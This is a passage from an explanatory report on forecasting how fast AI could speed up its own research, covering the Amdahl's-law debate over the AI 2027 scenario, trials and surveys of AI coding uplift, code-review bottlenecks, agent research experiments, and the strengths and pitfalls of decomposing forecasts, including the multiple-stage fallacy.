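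They estimate two of the links from published data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set the return to research at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, and put the response of capability to better algorithms at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, the remaining link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

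Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. An average of 15% per point would require about a ninefold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback has not been strong enough, but that it is probably getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes their conclusion safer. But an average since early 2025 could hide a much larger effect from the latest models. The threshold is also sensitive to their other figures. They assume that algorithmic efficiency is rising threefold a year, but mention an estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would have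 lowered the threshold to about 7%, and 9% would have been enough.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call these calculations "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, but they don't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

An acceleration might also begin and then stall. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would only halve, as Amdahl's law predicts for f = 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". A forecaster who extended the trend from the middle of a spurt would expect the milestone too early.

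### Does *AI 2027* bet against Amdahl's law?

The blogger Steve Newman estimates that, under the forecasts supporting the *AI 2027* scenario, people without AI would need well over a century to build superintelligence. The scenario shortens this to a few years by assuming that AI will speed up research by 5x when it becomes a superhuman coder, 25x when it becomes a superhuman researcher, and eventually 2,000x.

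In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman argues that such speed-ups are possible only if AI accelerates almost every part of the work. AI companies have to run experiments, clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and do much else. In a comment, he imagines 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40, and little or no better at the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can speed up by at most 100x. If all 200 activities were the same size, the limit would be only 20x. For a speed-up of 2,000x, the activities that AI doesn't accelerate could make up no more than 0.05% of the work.

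*AI 2027* anticipated a simpler version of this objection. It imagines an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to 2x. But if the AI chooses experiments that are each four times as valuable, progress could quadruple even if the AI saves no time. Newman accepts that better choices can compensate for some slow steps but doubts that they can compensate for all of them. He also expects AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learns to choose them well.

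Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that this was a more sophisticated objection than the one the team had been answering. He expects AI's abilities to be less uneven than Newman does. He thinks research taste improves all of research and does not depend on many separate skills. He also doubts that coding will be automated long before less clearly defined work, because coding projects that take people months are often poorly defined too.

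Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that Newman had misunderstood the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, as the scenario defines it, can do the whole job of the best human researcher, so an AI that was still bad at ten essential activities would not have reached the milestone. Greenblatt added that AI could overcome a bottleneck by speed alone. If it were only as good as people at Newman's last ten activities but did them 30 times as fast, the limit would rise from 100x to 3,000x.

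Newman replied that speed doesn't help if quality is too low, since a huge number of AI systems that choose poor experiments may be worth very little. But he agreed that his argument about Amdahl's law had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of the milestones. If a superhuman researcher has to do everything, he thinks *AI 2027* underestimates how long people would take to get there from a superhuman coder. If the milestone covers only a narrower set of research skills, he thinks the scenario overestimates the speed-up.

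Other forecasters can use his revised position. A slow step can delay the milestone if the milestone's definition requires AI to do that step. If it doesn't, the step can instead reduce the speed-up that follows. Forecasters count the step twice if they adjust both the date and the speed-up for it, and they miss it entirely if they date the milestone using a definition that leaves the step out but estimate the speed-up using one that includes it.

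Greenblatt thought that a shortage of compute was a better objection than Amdahl's law, because even a perfect researcher may have to wait for experiments. He answered that much better research taste might make the same compute more than 100 times as useful. He guessed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about ten times as well as the median one. An AI ahead of the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would use compute 100 times as well as that employee. This extrapolates far beyond any observed difference between people, and the result depends heavily on the starting guess. If the best employee were only four times as good as the median, the ratio Lifland later assumed for the value of each selected experiment, the same reasoning would give 16 times.

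Greenblatt thought that the speed-ups in *AI 2027* were too high and that its estimates of how long people would need without AI were somewhat too long. Overall, he expected progress after the superhuman coder to be somewhat slower than in the scenario, with a substantial chance that it would be much slower.

Newman suggested that forecasters count the research activities that AI speeds up even modestly, by 1.1x, 1.5x or 2x. If that number rises steadily, bottlenecks are probably not holding back progress much. If AI becomes extraordinarily fast at a few activities while the rest stay the same, the scenario is probably too optimistic.

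## Which steps hold AI research back now?

Writing code is probably no longer the slowest step in research at the leading AI companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 its AI model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and people were struggling to review it all. AI's research judgement also seems to lag behind its coding, although the evidence comes from small tests. Anthropic's employees say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before.

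### Writing code

Early measurements suggested that AI slowed people down. In the first half of 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers didn't notice the slowdown, and on average they overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points.

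METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time per task and the newcomers 4% less, but both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect on either group.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers kept some of their best uses of AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

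Omissions like that can hide nearly all the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20, a speed-up of 1.9x. If she withholds the long task from the trial, the results will show no speed-up.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using assumptions chosen to favour AI, it raises the overall speed-up from 6% to 20%. Even 20% is far below what many developers report, but the correction relies on guesses about unmeasured work. Some of the measured times are also doubtful, because developers often did something else while an AI agent worked.

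Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher figures. The AI Futures Project notes that the uplift staff reported rose from 1.25x to 4x in about seven months. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second comes from a poll of 130 research staff. Heavy users tend to report larger gains, so the difference between the groups probably makes the growth look smaller than it was.

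The size of the gain is harder to believe than its direction. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below 4x, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. By October 2026, users of the company's best internal model reported an average of 12x, twice what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Employees had given them with little effort in informal polls, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

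People may also report how much faster AI makes a task, when a forecaster cares about how much more valuable it makes their work. Suppose AI helps a researcher build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. She has saved that time only if she would have built the dashboard without AI. If it adds little to her project, her work is hardly more valuable than before.

METR (2026) tested this distinction in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI. The survey also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could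 inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

The survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and many of the other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. But selection is less likely to explain a gap between speed and value within the same group of people.

Records of finished work don't depend on people's memory. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By their estimates, the share of contributors' working days that produced more than 24 hours' worth of such work rose from about 1% in the second half of 2025 to 8% in the second quarter of 2026.

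No engineer could do that much in a day by hand, so this is good evidence that AI increased output. But it doesn't measure the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less, or something simpler. The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest.

### Reviewing code

Developers propose changes to shared code by submitting pull requests, which colleagues normally check before anyone merges them. AI can increase the number of pull requests much faster than a company can add people qualified to check them.

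*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks this process at a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year.

The company reached its target after ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09x, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, and subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the company's April 2026 level of use.

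That estimate depends on the method. Two alternative methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither of which was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with experience. They also checked whether developers had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

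The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped by checking less of the code by hand:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
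| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company relaxed its standard of review. If it had kept the old standard, reviewers would probably have become the bottleneck, and output would have risen less. Other companies could do the same, so a forecaster who treats human review as a fixed limit may overestimate how much it will slow research.

Lighter review could cause problems later. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers undid, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures could miss defects that appear later or make the code harder to maintain. In research, a missed bug can also produce a false result without breaking anything. If a bug in the sorting code had caused the small difference in the arithmetic experiment described earlier, the team might have done a large training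 run on an idea that doesn't work.

The company makes customer-support software, so its experience may not carry over directly to AI research. It put no limit on developers' use of AI, so He and colleagues see its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. With AI, output rose by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. An AI company with a young codebase might see gains closer to those in the newer repositories.

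Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in human review, but only for some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same share as before coding agents. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", contributors with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their code already got less review than other people's before they had agents, so AI explains only part of the difference.

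AI-written code may also take people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This increase is small compared with the growth in the volume of code.

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck there too. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. When the company tested it on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat website. That is useful, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but people or other safeguards would still need to catch the other two thirds or so.

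### Running experiments and judging the results

AI already does very well at experiments with a clear numerical goal. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI and asks them to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns against expecting speed-ups of this size in real training, because the result depends on how inefficient the original code is.

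Agents have also designed their own experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to use a weaker model to train a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. But their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and how to score it.

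Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions without giving them a score to optimize. The questions were the central ones from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the AI model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers, after months of work on the same questions, graded the results.

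The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

The agents proposed directions very similar to the original authors', so a lack of ideas does not seem to have been the main problem. But they tested those directions on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and took the poor results as proof that the ideas were wrong. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of the $3,000, even though their instructions encouraged them to use the rest.

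The agents also had good warning that the papers were weak, because other AI systems they asked for reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made and never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they mostly just added caveats to their findings. This supports the view of some participants in Field and colleagues' interviews that validating ideas would be harder for AI than producing them. It also suggests that better automated criticism would not be enough by itself, because the agents could not make good use of the criticism they got.

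Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew the work they were reading was written by AI. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because ordinary peer review has serious faults. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. Repeating one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them.

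The agents in the test also worked for six days without human supervision. A researcher who checked their work every morning could have told them to use a larger dataset or return to an idea they had dropped. If a few such corrections were enough, judgement would still be essential, but it would take so little human time that one person could direct many projects.

Anthropic similarly expects progress to speed up even if Claude never develops good research taste, because people can concentrate on setting directions while AI does the rest. It adds that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with few major new ideas. But employees already have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, and they will have more to choose between as AI makes more projects possible.

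Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at these choices. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another AI, which could see how each session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

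Anthropic had deliberately picked these moments because a better move was available, which made the researcher easier to beat. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the AI judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% and 20%, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time overall only if researchers chose badly in over two thirds of their decisions. For now, the model is more useful for giving researchers a second opinion than for replacing their judgment, and someone still has to recognise which opinion is better.

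A more favourable result comes from P-Zero Research, which is developing a test of research taste. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans". This led Eli Lifland to assume slightly faster progress in AI's research taste. But the test uses tasks with verifiable answers, whereas Kirgis's agents failed at deciding whether they had enough evidence to answer the question, which is hard to verify. Kirgis and colleagues also used an earlier model, Opus 4.8, so some of the difference could be real progress.

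Newer models still fall short on at least some professional work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six of them on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch does not build frontier models, so these results are only indirect evidence about research inside an AI company.

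### From faster steps to faster progress

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which applies Epoch's ratings to the company's own work, is meant to cover the whole process. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI led 26% of the work (level 4) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no area in which AI worked fully autonomously.

Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method for this and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The rise is large enough that moderate errors would not change its direction. But as Chan and colleagues warned, a high level of automation does not necessarily mean fast progress.

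METR measured progress more directly in its November 2026 assessment. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but was very unsure of this. Globaia, summarising the report, adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

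If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1x to 2x, the pace without AI would have been 1.2x, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. The work that AI leads is unlikely to explain all of this speed-up. Suppose the 26% in the index is a share of the original working time, and AI now does that work instantly. By Amdahl's law, the remaining work would limit the speed-up to about 1.35x, so AI must also have made people faster at the work they still direct. Anthropic's researchers likewise told METR that AI mostly helps them and does not yet make major contributions to model training by itself.

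The benchmark index could overstate the acceleration because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and agents do best on such tasks in experiments. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. But people outside Anthropic had reason to underestimate the acceleration. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Anthropic's published estimate for one recent model was 1.7x, and METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased Anthropic models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

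METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. So a shortage of compute has not stopped AI from speeding up research so far, though a lack of compute for experiments may have reduced the benefit.

The gap between employees' 12x and the company's 2x has two possible explanations. Employees may really be 12 times as productive, but compute and other limits keep research output from rising nearly as much. If output grows as labour to the power 0.25, as in the earlier example, 12 times the labour gives about 1.9 times the output. Alternatively, employees may be exaggerating, and the limits may be weaker. If employees are three times as productive and the exponent is 0.5, the company gets about 1.7 times the output.

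Both explanations roughly match the progress METR measured, but they imply different future speedups. If AI made labour another ten times as productive, research would speed up by a further 1.8x in the first case and 3.2x in the second. Forecasters cannot tell from the overall pace alone which explanation is closer to the truth. They also need a reliable measurement of how much AI helps individual researchers, which the trials and surveys have not yet provided.

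## When does breaking a forecast into parts make it more accurate?

Breaking a forecast into parts, which researchers call decomposition, helps most when people have little idea of the overall answer but know something about the parts. Experiments have shown this for quantities such as the world's wheat harvest. Some forecasters estimate whether AI will reach a milestone by a given year by multiplying the probabilities of several events. There is much less evidence about this method, and it can make almost anything look unlikely if done carelessly.

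### Experiments with quantities

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half of the students guessed the total directly. The others estimated six parts, including the US population, the share of families with a camera and the number of packs each Polaroid owner used. The researchers then combined these parts into a total.

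In one class group, the typical direct guess was too high or too low by a factor of 21, while the typical estimate combined from parts was off by a factor of 2.1. Across 13 such comparisons, decomposition did significantly better nine times and worse only once. It helped most with the questions students knew least about. But estimates for the hardest question, about the number of postcards sent in for a radio contest, were still far off with decomposition. In one group, the typical error on that question fell from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148.

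(The paper misprinted the correct answer as 66.5 billion postcards instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure without questioning it, which suggests how poor people's feel for very large numbers is.)

*Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) found a narrower benefit. MacGregor and Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems, six of which had answers of at least seven digits. In their results below, an error of 2x means an estimate was twice or half the correct answer.

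| Quantity | Correct answer | Typical error, direct | Typical error, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34x | 1.7x |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8x | 11x |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20x | 16x |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93x | 1.9x |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17x | 10x |
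| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 46x | 6.9x |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 3.71 | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9x | 47x |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10x | 20x |

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for the large quantities as approximately 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error from the other. Dividing the errors gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The individual results range from a 50-fold improvement for car accidents to a somewhat worse estimate for *TV Guide*, and only three of the five improvements are statistically significant. *Forecasting Principles* (Green, Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports that a later review by MacGregor, covering 15 tests from three studies, found a smaller improvement, with decomposition reducing error by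 42% when uncertainty was high.

Decomposition made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller quantities, although only the increase in error for Argentine immigrants was statistically significant. The number of presidents is easy to guess directly, so dividing the problem had little room to improve the estimate. The immigrants question was hard, but decomposition still made the error almost ten times as large.

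### Why decomposition can backfire

According to MacGregor and Armstrong, breaking a forecast into parts makes it more accurate only when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and the errors in the parts are not strongly correlated. For example, if two parts are both 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

The Argentine immigrants question failed the second condition because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. The upper quartile of the estimates was about ten times the lower quartile when people guessed the total directly, and about 140 times when they worked from parts. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected people to know one of the parts, the US population, but the median estimate was off by a factor of almost two. The wheat question met all the conditions, and decomposition reduced the ratio between its upper and lower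 quartiles from about 2,000 to about 8.

Suppose a forecaster's direct guess is typically off by a factor of ten. She could instead split the problem into four parts, make an estimate for each that is typically off by a factor of two, and multiply the estimates. If the errors are independent, they will usually cancel in part, and the product will typically be off by a factor of about four (2 to the power √4), which is better than the direct guess. If all four errors go the same way, the product will be off by a factor of 16 (2⁴), which is worse.

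In an AI forecast, one mistaken belief can affect every part. Someone who overestimates how quickly AI is improving will probably be too optimistic about coding, choosing experiments and interpreting results, so the errors in those estimates won't be independent even if each is made separately.

Forecasters can check for some of these problems before trusting a decomposition. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest collecting both direct and recombined estimates from about 20 people and comparing how much each kind varies. If the direct estimates vary less, the forecaster should use the direct estimate. This check can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

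Decomposition reduces overconfidence only slightly. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. People who estimated the parts expected 33% to be that close, but only 9% were.

### How many parts to use

Armstrong and colleagues did not settle how finely to divide a problem. Andradóttir and Bier studied this question mathematically in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997), but for a different kind of decomposition. In theirs, the forecaster estimates a quantity under each of several possible conditions, then averages the estimates, weighted by each condition's probability. They found that, depending on the problem, decomposition could always help, never help, or help only near a particular number of conditions.

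Andradóttir and Bier consider it unreasonable to assume, as earlier analyses had, that estimates stay equally precise as the number of conditions grows. A forecaster might have sensible views about when AI will automate coding with and without a chip shortage. If she also distinguishes two levels of investment, two rates of algorithmic progress and two outcomes for data, she has to estimate 16 dates and 16 probabilities. She may know nothing useful about most of those combinations, and by the end she may be too tired to think carefully.

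Dividing a forecast further is worth the effort when the forecaster has evidence about the smaller parts, such as separate measurements of how quickly AI writes code and how often people accept it. A list of sixty research tasks is not necessarily better than a list of four stages.

Breaking a forecast into parts may help less when forecasters have to choose the parts themselves, as AI forecasters normally do. In the 1975 experiments, the researchers wrote the parts for the students. When they compared 11 students who devised their own parts with 11 who were given a list, those who devised their own did worse on both questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

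### How far almanac questions resemble AI dates

The dates of AI milestones are uncertain enough to make decomposition worth trying. In December 2025, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of the Automated Coder ran from about one and a half years away to about 59 years away, a factor of roughly 40. But a date is not an extreme number like the size of a wheat harvest, because people can easily imagine "ten years" even if they have little reason to believe it.

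The almanac questions also had parts, such as families and cameras, that anyone who had lived in the United States knew something about. People can also learn about some parts of an AI forecast, such as how fast companies are buying chips. Other parts, such as how much human judgement research will need once AI does everything else, may be harder to estimate than the date itself.

The participants had no data to work from, whereas AI forecasters have measured trends to extrapolate. Decomposition therefore has to be more accurate than extrapolation, which is harder than improving on an unaided guess.

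Errors in the parts also affect a date differently from a product. In the film question, a tenfold error in any part caused a tenfold error in the answer. Suppose a forecaster assumes an Automated Coder needs a time horizon ten times as long as it really does. If horizons double every four months, this mistake adds about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months, to her forecast. If she instead gets the growth rate wrong and assumes they double every eight months, the wait she calculates will be twice as long as it should be. A rough estimate is therefore more acceptable for the required horizon than for the growth rate.

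The experiments are a reason to try decomposition, and they reveal some ways it can fail, but they do not show that it improves AI forecasts. Researchers could score estimates of the wheat harvest the same day by looking up the answer, which is not possible for an AI milestone that has not happened.

### Chains of required events

A common way to forecast whether something will happen by a given year is to list everything that would have to happen first, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

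That calculation assumes the steps are independent. Suppose instead that AI research might turn out to be easy to automate or hard to automate, with equal probability. If it is easy, each step has a 98% chance. If it is hard, each has a 62% chance. The average for every step is still 80%, but the chance that all ten happen is

½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 41%

Almost all of this comes from the easy case, where the whole chain has an 82% chance, compared with less than 1% in the hard case. The steps are linked because the forecaster doesn't know which case is real, even though no step directly causes another.

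Multiplication still gives the right answer if each probability is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

In the example, the first step has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds, research is more likely to be the easy kind, so the second step has an 84% chance. After five successes, the sixth has a 95% chance, and after nine, the tenth has a 97% chance. The ten conditional probabilities multiply to 41%. Using 80% for every step makes the forecast too low because it ignores what earlier successes imply about later steps.

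### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example, described in the encyclopedia entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and therefore about 2% overall.

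By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's original figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets implied 75%. According to the entry, the low initial forecast may have been reasonable, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only even odds at the fifth.

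Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's description of three errors. One is that people may multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even those who know to use conditional probabilities struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds if several surprising things happened.

Forecasters may also overlook other ways to reach the outcome. Suppose the cost of running an AI has to fall 100-fold. Better algorithms might cut the cost 2-fold, 10-fold or 50-fold, with equal probability, and better chips might independently do the same. A forecaster who requires at least a 10-fold cut from each would calculate a 44% chance (⅔ × ⅔). But a 2-fold cut from one and a 50-fold cut from the other would also be enough, so the true chance is 67%. Using conditional probabilities wouldn't fix this error, because the forecast would still leave out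 some of the ways to succeed.

The third error is to give every step a middling probability. If a ten-step chain has an 80% chance of succeeding, each step needs a probability of about 98% on average, which many people would feel uncomfortable writing down. A sceptic can exploit this discomfort by adding steps until the product is as small as he likes. Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method.

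Kaufman disagrees with Yudkowsky, who had criticised his estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning whether future technology could revive people frozen after death. He replies that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for alternative routes but found none likely enough to matter. He also denies that he was a motivated sceptic, saying that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

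He admits that his first version was flawed because it included so many categories of "other" failures that their combined chance was 75%. He also agrees that people struggle to imagine surprising successes, and sees this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he thinks going through the steps makes people less likely to overlook obstacles.

Kaufman's best example is the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will complete a process such as an online purchase. If 20% of visitors put an item in the basket and half of those visitors pay, 10% of visitors buy something. Kaufman says these estimates work much better than guessing the final rate directly. That is not very surprising, because a business can observe thousands of customers, and it measures the payment rate only among those who have already put something in the basket, so the rate is automatically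 conditional. An AI forecaster has to imagine the conditions and has no past cases to count.

Other defenders of the method point out that the multiplication rule is true. They think the mistakes are treating optional stages as required and raising the probabilities of later stages too little to reflect earlier successes. This view is more useful to forecasters than Yudkowsky's ban because they can check for these specific mistakes. Forecasters can make both mistakes with two steps or avoid them with ten.

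The opposite error occurs with lists of alternative paths. Suppose someone names ten ways AI could automate research and gives each a 10% chance. If the paths are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If all ten depend on the same breakthrough, it could be as low as 10%. People who avoid extreme numbers can also inflate the total by giving 10% to a path that deserves 1%. A forecaster who lists ten possible bottlenecks and concludes that one will surely cause a delay makes the same mistake, but it biases the forecast toward later dates.

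### Tests with yes-or-no events

Few researchers have tested whether multiplying probabilities makes forecasts more accurate. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds the evidence weak on both sides. It quotes a 2006 review in which Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research on decomposition in the previous 25 years. Many of the successes in that review came from separating sales or other figures into components such as trend and seasonal variation, which is very different from judging whether a series of unprecedented events will happen.

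Some experiments have tested a related method on probabilities. To forecast whether a factory will open on time, a person might estimate a 10% chance of a strike, a 30% chance of opening on time if there is a strike, and an 80% chance if there isn't. The combined probability is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 75%. Unlike the calculation for a chain of required events, this one includes the case where the first event does not happen.

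*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which business students used this method on 32 general knowledge questions. Their answers were more accurate than direct estimates, and more consistent when they answered the same questions again. Combining several judgements seems to have reduced random errors and made extreme probabilities less common.

Decomposition did less well in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), which compares people's direct forecasts with four ways of combining their answers about parts of the problem. Direct forecasts beat the version based on expected-utility maximisation, which assumes that an adversary picks whichever action serves its aims best. That version produced too many probabilities near 0 or 1 because its rule for combining the answers was too rigid, though the answers themselves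 may have been sensible.

Experiments with language models have not settled the question either. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), breaking questions into parts gave a worse Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts, than one basic prompt. Every other strategy, including looking at base rates and reading the news, also did worse than that prompt, so the problem may have been that those older models followed complicated instructions poorly.

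A newer system breaks a question into parts but doesn't multiply the answers. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI agent that divides a question into one to five subquestions. Other agents forecast these without knowing the main question, and a final forecaster uses their answers as additional information. The final forecaster can ignore a poor subquestion, which would be impossible if all the answers were multiplied together.

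### A forecast of less than 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, used a long chain to forecast AI. Their milestone was AI that could do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043. They listed ten steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
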